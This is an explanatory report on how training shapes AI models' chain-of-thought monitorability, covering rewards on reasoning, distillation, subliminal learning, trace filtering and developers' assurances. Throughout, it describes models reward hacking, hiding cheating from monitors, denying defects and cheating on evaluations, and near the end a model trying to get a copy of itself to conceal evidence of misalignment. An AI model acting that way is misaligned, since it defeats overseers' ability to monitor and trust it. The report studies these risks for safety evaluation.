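| Misbehaviour (hacking the tests; denying a defect) | 86.3% → 26.6% | 55.6% → 24.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| Misbehaviour the monitor missed, as a share of attempts | about 85% → about 17% | about 34% → about 2% |

The coding model also produced working programs in 48.6% of attempts instead of 11.2%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks, but it also flagged 20.1% of the attempts that weren't hacks, and the model solved only 20.7% of the tasks. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than half of the remaining hacks. The support model had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases before the researchers taught it to, so it was still far from its original behaviour.

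A model can become easier to monitor by admitting what it does, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or by doing something else that it has no reason to hide, which they call replacement. The coding model's behaviour improved mostly through replacement. After retraining, it wrote reasoning that would have led even the old version to correct code. Its remaining hacks were easier to spot, which suggests some revelation as well, but a drop in hidden misbehaviour does not imply an equal rise in admissions.

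The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately damaged, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Monitors read partial traces from this model and predicted whether its final response would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the method raised one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) from 60.5% to 70.2%. The same monitor gained 3 to 5 points on two similar test sets. Guessing would score 50%, so these traces were still poor predictors.

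*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which had the same lead researchers as the later paper, combined an earlier version of the same reward with the penalty for triggering the monitor, to prevent hacking. The model stopped hacking on the Python tasks and never started on the mathematics task. On the Lean 4 task it hacked less but didn't stop.

The obvious way to game a reward for reasoning that makes the answer predictable is to copy the answer into the reasoning. The researchers tested this by telling gpt-oss-120b that its evaluator used such a reward. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A language model judged only about 1% of attempts to be deliberate gaming, and the reward rose little, so the researchers consider the problem small. But over half of the traces changed visibly when the model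 was told one fact about the grader, and a more capable model might infer that fact without being told.

Nobody has yet shown that these gains last. Anwar and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor. Researchers had also deliberately caused the damage in all three damaged models. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't keep the ability to conceal its reasoning. They measured CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, and found no meaningful increase after accounting for trace length.

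### Towards what?

Baker and colleagues rewarded traces that did not look like cheating, while Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces that reveal what comes next. Both put direct pressure on the CoT, so an evaluator who learns that a developer trained on the reasoning also has to ask what the reward favoured. For DeepSeek's R1, the language bonus was fairly harmless, but the safety reward model is more worrying because it could penalise a harmful thought.

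A reward intended to make a model's reasoning more honest could also change its answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes a reward for admitting the influence of a cue that researchers have added to the prompt. The model earns 4 points if its answer follows the cue and its trace gives the cue as a reason, loses 2 if only one of those is true, and earns nothing if neither is. Because following the cue and admitting it scores higher than ignoring it, a model could raise its score by becoming easier to sway. An evaluator who saw many traces admitting a cue's influence would have to check whether the model had also begun to follow cues more often.

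Training can also reduce disclosure when its goal is unrelated to monitoring. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical reasoning that the researchers had rewritten in the style of a persona. The examples did not teach concealment or evasion, but the models disclosed less in their reasoning afterwards. They remained more monitorable on side tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, which again suggests that training reduces habitual disclosure before it reduces the reasoning a task requires.

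Asking only about rewards can also miss training that affects the CoT. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes changing how the training algorithm updates the model while leaving the attempts, rewards and advantages unchanged. The method aims to make information relevant to the answer reach it through the written reasoning. A developer that used such a method could accurately say that no reward depended on the CoT, but the model's traces would still differ from those of a model trained in the usual way.

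### What small experiments can say about frontier training

Most of these experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, one narrow task at a time and a loophole that the researchers had made easy to find. The researchers had to fine-tune the Python model on examples of hacking, and hint at the negative numbers, before the behaviour was common enough to study. These experiments can show that an effect is possible. They can also separate causes, because researchers can train the same model with and without a grader and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this with a released model. The researchers also measure misbehaviour independently of the trace, so when a trace mentions none, they can tell whether the model behaved well or misbehaved without saying so.

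These experiments cannot show how much a model's reasoning can be graded before the model starts to hide things. The Python model began to hide its hacking after about 400 training steps, and Baker and colleagues' agent did so about a quarter of the way through its run, but both were trained against a monitor on a single kind of task. A frontier model trains on many kinds, and a grader might see its reasoning in only a few of them. Baker and colleagues leave open whether obfuscation would then appear in all kinds of task at once or at different times in each. Training on the ungraded tasks might keep the model candid, or the model might start leaving things out of its reasoning on those tasks too, as in the study by Hadida and colleagues.

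It is also unclear whether results from small models overstate the danger. In the experiments that produced hidden hacking, the hacks were simple and the monitor could not see the actions, both of which make hacking easier to hide. Developers can give their monitors the full record of what an agent did, and more complicated misbehaviour may require planning in writing. But larger models can do more without writing it down, and they may be better at inferring what a grader rewards. The strongest evidence from a frontier model is still Baker and colleagues' finding that a model openly named its hacks while its reward came from the tests, and that model dates from early 2025.

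Results from a small model and a large one can differ without contradicting each other. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it found no clear loss of monitorability in its affected models, though it still expected that enough pressure on the CoT would reduce monitorability. In its 2025 experiment, the hidden hacking came from a reward that the agent could earn only by satisfying the monitor on every task. An accidental grader may see only a fraction of the traces and affect only a fraction of the reward. No published experiment on a small model shows how to convert one amount of pressure into the other.

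## Reasoning copied from other models or written synthetically

Developers can also shape a model's reasoning without a reward, by training it to imitate existing reasoning. When a student model learns from text written by another model, the teacher, the technique is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

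In the update rule for reinforcement learning, the advantage A determines whether training makes a trace more or less likely. Imitation has no A:

change in θ = η × [∇ log P(c | x) + ∇ log P(y | x, c)]

The trace c and answer y come from a dataset instead of the model's own attempts. Training makes every token in that dataset more likely, including idle remarks and false reasons, so whoever chooses the data shapes the reasoning.

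### DeepSeek's 800,000 samples

Many training recipes begin with a warm start, in which the model imitates example traces before RL so that its first attempts are readable and sometimes succeed. DeepSeek chose the examples for R1's warm start partly for their style. Guo, Yang and colleagues explain that they did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". They acknowledge that users may trust this style more than they should.

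After the first RL stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, which means having a model attempt each problem several times and keeping only the attempts that pass a filter. The answer had to be correct, which DeepSeek checked with rules or by having its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, compare it with a reference answer. To keep the reasoning readable, DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. For some of these, it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer.

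DeepSeek trained R1 and six smaller models on this file. Four of the smaller models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not use RL on the smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with RL instead.

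DeepSeek never graded the reasoning of the six distilled models, but most of the reasoning they copied came from a model that had been rewarded for keeping to one language, and all of the traces from that model had passed a filter for appearance. DeepSeek collected the samples before R1's last RL stage, when the safety reward model's input included the reasoning, so the six models did not copy the effects of that reward model even though they carry R1's name. To know what a student inherited, an evaluator has to know which version of the teacher wrote the text.

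### A filter can do a grader's work

The coding agent from the earlier example always cheats and admits it in 90% of its traces. If a developer collects 1,000 of its attempts and all of them pass the tests, a filter that checks only the test results keeps them all. A student model that imitates these attempts learns to cheat every time and to admit it about 90% of the time.

Now suppose that the developer also filters for quality, and that the filter discards 80% of the candid traces because a plan to skip the tests reads like careless work. The file then holds 180 candid traces and 100 silent ones, so the silent share has risen from 10% to 36%. In general:

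odds of silence after filtering = odds before × (share of silent traces kept ÷ share of candid traces kept)

In this example, each round of filtering multiplies by 5 the odds that a trace doesn't mention the cheating. If the student reproduced the mixture exactly and the developer repeated the process with the student's own traces, the share of traces that don't mention it would reach 74% after the second round and 93% after the third, though the agent would still cheat every time. This would happen without any trace losing reward, and even if the developer never intended it.

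Developers commonly filter training data by inspecting the reasoning, and with good reason. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the reasoning of the same open model. It recommends checking each step of a trace, then repairing or rejecting flawed traces before training. Many strong entries also shortened long traces to fit a token limit.

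The winning team in that contest trained its model on traces generated by solvers. Each trace records a procedure for solving the puzzle, even if no language model has ever reasoned that way. This can help a monitor if the trained model follows the steps, because each one is explicit and checkable. But the trace's tidy form comes from the solver, so it isn't evidence that the model's written reasoning is transparent in other respects.

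When the filter is a language model, its preferences may affect the student in ways that its instructions don't specify. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model scored a student's outputs during RL, and some of the judge's traits, including undesirable dispositions, passed to the student even though the student never saw any text the judge had written. That experiment used the scores as rewards, but a judge that selects training examples could have a similar effect, because its scores determine which texts the student imitates.

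### What a model inherits from its predecessors

Developers also train new models on text from earlier ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the answers or traces from successful attempts, and mix them into a later model's pretraining or warm-start data. Although the attempts are selected for success at the task, Forethought thinks the later model could inherit values and goals as well as skills, because a model that imitates a lot of another's reasoning also learns what kind of writer would produce it. Forethought expects developers to be able to train away narrow, easily noticed habits, but thinks abstract attitudes could be much harder to change.

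In May 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a similar argument about monitorability in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of previous ones. If training had made a previous model's reasoning less monitorable, the new model might copy the problem. OpenAI's staff would then find the cause very hard to trace, because the graders that read the reasoning would have been used in the previous model's training, not the new one's.

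Redwood Research considers it plausible that inheritance and spillover each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading it was reviewing. It concludes that activists and company staff should not focus too heavily on preventing graders from seeing the CoT.

A commenter on the review suggested that imitation could reduce monitorability even if nothing was wrong with the source. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, and the model might then keep it looking nice where it would otherwise have learned to write about misaligned goals. The commenter was unsure how much this matters, since a model without such examples might reason in the style of ordinary chatbot answers, which may be no more faithful. The commenter guessed that fine-tuning before RL makes little difference, provided it doesn't cause broader misbehaviour.

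A developer could address Redwood's concern by taking traces only from a model with a well-documented history. That would not address the commenter's concern, because even a model with no problems in its history can write reasoning that looks nice.

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a student model can inherit a teacher model's trait even when its training data is filtered to remove references to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their procedure. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for instance with an instruction that it loves cats, then have it answer unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers. They remove any answer that refers to the trait, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and ask this student questions such as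 what its favourite animal is. The student often names the teacher's favourite.

Cloud and colleagues used number sequences in their main experiments, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that they also transmitted traits through code and reasoning traces. They found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the transfer. A reader checking each trace for suspicious content would have no reason to notice those tokens.

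*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that researchers observe the effect most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. R1 meets this condition, because R1 and the model that wrote most of its 800,000 samples both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The six distilled models started as Qwen and Llama models, so they don't meet it. They could still copy anything visible in the text, such as its tone and what it usually leaves out, since ordinary imitation doesn't require a shared base model.

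A test by the company CTGT fits this pattern. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) measured censorship in DeepSeek V4 Flash with 76 pairs of questions, each matching a question on a topic sensitive in China with a control. The model scored about 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions. The researchers then trained American open-weight models on its outputs about finance. These student models improved at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. CTGT has an interest in this result because it works with financial companies and has released one of the students. The test also measured only censorship in answers, so a student could pass it while still copying the teacher's way of reasoning.

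*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that the effect may depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If it does, the effect may not occur when a developer updates all of a model's weights. The results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cannot settle this because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

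Even when traits pass between models, they don't usually grow stronger. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through successive generations of models, each trained on the one before. In most runs the traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. But a steady trait is enough for Redwood's argument, which only requires a flaw to survive from one model to the next.

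Subliminal learning experiments typically test preferences, such as a favourite animal, so we can only infer what they imply for monitorability. But a student model can learn to omit things by copying reasoning that omits them. A filter can remove every sentence that mentions cats, though it would miss a trace in which the teacher cheated and didn't say so. To detect this, a developer would have to compare each trace with what the teacher actually did.

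### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

Someone who wants to distil another company's closed model usually has only its answers, its actions and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. The company that owns the model decides what the summary contains, for reasons unrelated to the new model being trained on it.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, found that a student model can learn a good deal from a teacher without seeing the teacher's original reasoning. They trained small Qwen models on a teacher's actions, left the reasoning part of each example empty, and penalised the student for drifting from its original behaviour to limit other changes. When they let the student reason again, it reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher. It learned more when the examples included short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block. The table shows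 success rates on AppWorld, a set of tasks for AI agents in simulated everyday apps.

| Student | Teacher | What the student learned from | Success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 7% → 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 12% → 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 7% → 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model | Visible outputs and OpenAI's summaries | 7% → 48% |

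This method largely preserves the student's style of reasoning, but that is limited reassurance for a monitor because the student now acts partly on habits from a teacher whose full reasoning it never saw. The student's own reasoning might explain those actions correctly or give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with them, and success rates can't show which.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much more cyber capability transfers to a student model when it has access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users can normally see: the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use. In the comparison, it also had the exact traces.

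*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on exact traces did better than the other students after supervised fine-tuning on coding and defensive security work and a little RL. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a finding that justifies hiding its traces. The result is still plausible because a trace can contain intermediate steps that the answer and the summary leave out. O'Shei objects that users need those steps too, since a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

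Exact traces are valuable, so other developers have a reason to try to obtain them, and OpenAI has not always protected them well. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average. The rate fell to 0.2% with new safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can also train a model to reconstruct a plausible trace from an answer and a summary. A student model trained on such reconstructions copies a guess about how the teacher reasoned.

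A model's owner may have altered its traces to hinder copying. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for an owner to change which tokens a model outputs so that its traces become much less useful for training a student, with little loss in the model's own performance. Anyone who trains a student on such traces also copies the owner's changes.

Outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell from a finished model where its reasoning came from. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports on researchers who gave open-weight models the first few words of hidden traces from closed ones. On certain prompts, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 produced continuations strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open-weight models showed no such similarity to the Claude model. The researchers said their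 work could not establish that distillation was the cause.

### Rewritten reasoning and documents about monitors

A developer may also rewrite traces before training on them, or train on documents that contain no reasoning. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, training on persona-style rewrites lowered a small model's average monitorability from 0.94 to 0.68. A score of 1 means the monitor caught every hidden side task without a false alarm. The paper also cites Haskins and colleagues (2026) for evidence that models can begin to obfuscate after learning about a monitor from their training documents.

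Both effects occurred without a reward that depended on the reasoning. A developer who searched the persona rewrites for deception would have found nothing to remove. OpenAI has separately found that model-generated training data can raise CoT controllability, so the concern is not limited to unusual personas.

Imitation can also make reasoning more candid. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes fine-tuning that teaches models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt influences them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The researchers also trained models with rewards for following such cues, even when the cues pointed to a wrong answer. All the models learned to exploit the cues. Those that had learned to acknowledge cues almost always admitted using them, while standard models usually argued for the cued answer as if they had reached it on its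 merits.

### How an ungraded chain of thought can still be shaped

Suppose a developer accidentally penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought. The developer fixes the fault but keeps the model's successful attempts, and trains a new model on them before starting RL. During RL, the developer scores only the new model's answers. The developer can truthfully say that it did not grade the new model's chain of thought, even though the earlier penalty has shaped that reasoning.

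RL on answers alone would not reliably undo this, because it rewards silent cheating no less than candid cheating. Honest work could still replace both kinds of cheating if it earned more reward, but any remaining cheating would be mostly silent.

The same applies to good habits. If the warm start had come from a model that wrote openly about its cheating, RL on answers alone would on average preserve that openness. The developer could truthfully make the same statement about either model.

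## What developers say about training on reasoning

Outsiders rarely see a developer's graders or training data, so most of what they know about how a company trained a model's reasoning comes from the company's own statements. These may be advice to the industry, answers to an evaluator's questions, or sentences in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The statements cover different parts of training, and which parts they cover often depends on a single word.

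### OpenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment in which an agent learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. Based on the results, OpenAI recommended against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". The recommendation was meant for all developers of such models and did not include an account of how OpenAI had trained its own. OpenAI did not rule out lighter supervision but urged extreme caution even with that. It hoped that later research would find a safe way to train on reasoning directly.

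Companies also have a commercial motive for cleaning up traces, because unrestricted reasoning may break their rules on what users can see. OpenAI suggested having a second model summarise or sanitise the trace, so that users get acceptable text without the reasoning model being trained to write it.

OpenAI said more about its own practice in August 2025, when it answered questions from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own and what risks follow. It said there had been "no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning". It also said METR had no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume, but a reader can learn little from this without knowing what METR assumed.

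The first answer is more specific, but it describes pressure towards a particular result. A model may learn to hide its thoughts if a safety grader reads its reasoning and marks down anything harmful, even though nobody added the grader for that purpose. A company could use such a grader and still believe that it had applied no pressure to hide anything.

The wording changed again in May 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally read some of its models' reasoning. The announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, gives the company's policy as "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL". This covers only penalties during RL, and "avoid" describes an aim rather than a guarantee.

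OpenAI has published more about its finished models than about their training. The training section of its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is as general as the one in the GPT-5 card and also names no graders. The card reports at length how well a monitor could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI has added such results to the cards of older models back to o3. It has also released test data and code so that other developers can report their own results, although some of the tests depend on private or restricted data. These measurements are useful because an outsider can interpret at least part of them without trusting an account of the training.

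In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" but acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

OpenAI has not said where the limit lies. A limit also needs a fixed test, and the tests are still changing. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported substantial drops in monitorability on two sets of tests, one about memory and one about scheming. After staff read individual cases, it concluded that faulty scoring might explain much of both drops and decided to leave these tests out of future cards until it had improved them. That decision may be sound, but outsiders could not hold the company to a limit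 if it can replace the test after a poor result.

The overview credits Astra's better behaviour to improvements ranging from its pretraining data to OpenAI's "grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't describe what the graders read. An OpenAI researcher has said publicly that direct pressure on the chain of thought did not cause the fall in monitorability. The system card mentions research into training methods that would encourage monitorability without encouraging obfuscation. Depending on how they work, such methods could put direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI might then have to choose between keeping reasoning ungraded and keeping it monitorable, so if OpenAI later said it had trained on reasoning, that would not necessarily be bad news.

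### Anthropic

Anthropic was at first inconsistent about disclosing whether training had acted on a model's reasoning. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in autumn 2025, had a section on the faithfulness of the model's reasoning but did not include this information. Anthropic included it soon afterwards in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November without it, and Anthropic added a paragraph about it on 5 December.

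According to that paragraph, no reward or penalty in the reinforcement learning of these three models depended on the content of their reasoning. This is broader than OpenAI's wording because it covers rewards as well as penalties, and all content, whether or not it is misaligned.

The paragraph's next sentence says that earlier stages of Opus 4.5's training used some supervised data with reasoning written by prior models, which the paragraph doesn't name. Few developers disclose this, and evaluators need to know it because the model may have copied habits that a grader reinforced in one of those models. The card's list of changes describes the addition only as a clarification that Anthropic had continued to refrain "from training on the model's chain of thought", and doesn't mention that Opus 4.5 had imitated other models' reasoning.

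The same card contains evidence that training can change what a model writes about its situation even when nobody rewards or penalises the remarks. On some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often commented that it seemed to be in a test, increasingly so as training went on. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed kinds of training tasks and data that it suspected of encouraging these comments. It added no new data to reduce them and did not directly discourage them. An early version of Opus 4.5 made fewer such comments than Sonnet 4.5, but they became more frequent during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic suspects this was partly because training taught the model to think more carefully about why a user might be asking something.

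None of this contradicts Anthropic's assurance. The company chose training data partly by looking at what an earlier model had written, and it taught the new model a way of reasoning about prompts. Either can change a reasoning trace even if no reward depends on it. Removing whole categories of data is imprecise, and Anthropic's attempt only partly succeeded. But a developer that repeated the process many times, each time keeping the data that produced the least worrying reasoning, would be selecting for reasoning that looks harmless.

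Anthropic has also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In each report, the company argues that the model is aligned enough, or monitored closely enough, for the risk from misaligned goals to be acceptable. This gives outside reviewers a fuller argument to examine than a paragraph in a system card. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a review of the pilot report, which Anthropic wrote about Claude Opus 4.

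In 2026, Anthropic discovered that graders had accidentally read the reasoning of released models, so its statements about training are best read as reports of what it intended and believed at the time.

### Google, Meta and other developers

By autumn 2025, as far as outside researchers could tell, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said publicly whether they trained against their models' reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers had signed the July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, but the paper represents its authors' views, not necessarily their employers', and it stops short of recommending that developers not grade reasoning.

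Some information on Google and Meta comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, and concluded that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this conclusion was based partly on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

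Besides the companies' statements, METR had information about the models' architectures, from which it concluded that none of them could carry out long chains of dependent steps without writing them down. It also measured how well the models did on four benchmarks without reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be. If a company's statement turned out to be wrong, the architectural argument would still hold for hard tasks, but it would be weaker evidence about misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

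The assessment did not include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) or Moonshot AI. METR has tested some of the Chinese models separately. On its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement", while most of its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships. An evaluator can download the weights of a DeepSeek or Qwen model and read every trace, but has to get the training history from what the developer publishes.

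### What DeepSeek's disclosure makes possible

Two of the rewards that DeepSeek disclosed for R1, the language bonus and the safety reward model's score, depended on the reasoning. The language bonus is the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 950 English words gets 0.95 on an English question. This puts direct pressure on the reasoning because the bonus is calculated from the text of the trace, but it does not favour hiding cheating over admitting it in the same language. Replacing an English sentence that admits cheating with an innocent English sentence of the same length leaves the bonus unchanged. The bonus could still remove information if R1 left out a passage it would otherwise have written in Chinese, rather than translating it.

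The safety reward model could train R1 to leave dangerous knowledge out of its traces. Suppose a user asks how to make a poison and R1 refuses. In one trace it works through the recipe before refusing, and in another it refuses at once. Both responses end in the same refusal, but a grader that evaluates the whole response, including the trace, might score the first one lower. Training would then favour traces without the recipe. That might be an improvement, since R1's users can read its reasoning. However, an evaluator who finds no dangerous knowledge in R1's traces on such prompts has learned little about whether R1 has it.

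DeepSeek also reports that the safety reward model did not score mathematics or coding problems. An omission in R1's reasoning about a chemical weapon is therefore more suspect than one in its reasoning about an equation, although habits learned on one kind of prompt may carry over to others. An evaluator could not draw this distinction if DeepSeek had said only that it put some pressure on R1's reasoning.

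Because the recipe is public, we can also see what other companies' assurances would have sounded like if DeepSeek had used them:

- Of R1-Zero, DeepSeek could truthfully have said that no reward depended on the content of the reasoning, because the grader looked only at the answer and the tags.
- It could have said the same of the six distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning at all. These models had nevertheless imitated traces that DeepSeek had filtered for their appearance.
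- Of R1 itself, it could not have said this. But it might have said in good faith that it had put no pressure on R1 to hide misaligned reasoning, since it had introduced the safety reward model to catch harmful content.

So a developer could give an assurance much like the one METR received about GPT-5 even if a safety grader had scored the model's reasoning. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether it used such a grader.

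### An assurance, word by word

A typical assurance might read: "We do not intentionally apply strong, direct optimization pressure to the chain of thought of our reasoning models during RL." No company has used exactly this sentence. The table lists its qualifying words, along with others from the statements above, and what each one leaves uncovered.

| Wording | Who used it | What could still have shaped the reasoning |
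|---|---|---|
| "intentionally" | Companies' statements, as METR summarised them in 2026 | A software fault that passed the reasoning to a grader |
| "strong" | OpenAI, March 2025 | A small penalty over a long training run |
| "direct" or "directly" | OpenAI, March and August 2025 | Spillover from rewards for answers; a reward model built on ratings from people who had seen the reasoning |
| "to hide or obfuscate" | OpenAI, August 2025 | A grader installed for safety or quality that happened to favour silence |
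| "penalizing" | OpenAI, May 2026 | A bonus for reasoning that reads well |
| "misaligned reasoning" | OpenAI, May 2026 | Scores for length, language, style or harmful subject matter |
| "content" | Anthropic, December 2025 | Incentives on the length or layout of the trace |
| "during RL" | OpenAI, May 2026; Anthropic in similar words | Imitation of other models' reasoning, filtering of examples, documents about monitors |
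| "frontier reasoning models" | OpenAI, March 2025 | Grading of a smaller or older model whose traces the new model later copied |
| "chain of thought" or "reasoning text" | Both companies | Grading of notes, plans and messages that the model wrote outside its reasoning |
| "to look legible" | Companies' statements, as METR summarised them in 2026 | Training the reasoning to look harmless |

Of these gaps, "during RL" leaves out the most, because it excludes every stage before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's extra sentence about supervised data partly addresses this by acknowledging the gap. The word "strong" may matter less than it appears to, since a developer that mistakenly graded the reasoning on a few tasks may have done less damage than one that imitated a badly trained predecessor throughout its warm start.

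Developers' statements about "chain of thought" are likely to leave out more of a model's reasoning over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with their tool use and their communication with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, and he acknowledged that this blurs the boundary OpenAI is trying to preserve. For example, an agent might write a plan in a message to a second agent. If a grader reads the message and penalises a plan to cheat, training encourages the first agent to leave such plans out of its messages. The developer can still say that no grader saw the chain of thought, because its software classes the message as output. But largely the same weights produce the messages and the chain of thought, so the model could learn to leave such plans out of its chain of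 thought too.

A developer could give a much more informative assurance by stating that no score, filter or edit at any stage of training depended on the reasoning text of the model, or of any model whose text it imitated, and then listing the exceptions. Most developers would need a long list. Even if there were no exceptions, training on the model's outputs could still have changed its reasoning, an effect called spillover.

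The narrow wording need not be evasive. A company may be protecting a training method, or may have checked only the graders that worried it most. Testing whether a new safety technique encourages obfuscation also adds a great deal of work for the researchers developing it. Until somebody does that work, the company can honestly say that it knows of no pressure to obfuscate.

### How METR uses the answers

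METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows why an evaluator asks developers for statements about training on reasoning. METR wanted to know whether GPT-5 was deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR decide that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating.

Because that conclusion depended partly on how OpenAI had trained the reasoning, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR also had some evidence from a separate study of its own, in which it gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information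 for a monitor to detect that it had used the clue.

METR's Lucas Sato confirmed in an online discussion that METR had redacted additional details and specific language from the public version of the checklist, along with some longer extracts from the reasoning. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. But what an assurance covers can depend on its exact wording, so readers who see only part of that wording have to rely on METR's judgement as well as OpenAI's honesty.

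In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought, and updated its answers to the main claims in a questionnaire that METR had developed for the Frontier Risk Report. Raw access meant that METR did not have to depend on a summary, but it does not show how the reasoning came to read as it does.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither a robust measurement. Undetected cheating would have raised even the lower figure, so the capability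 estimate depended partly on how visible the cheating was.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents. It reasoned that worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power, would probably also have come to light. METR credited this visibility to practices that included OpenAI not training against the chain of thought.

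METR said that, by this argument, it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the current model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR therefore wanted assurance that further training was not simply making models better at evading the monitors. It said a conventional evaluation before release could not establish this, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

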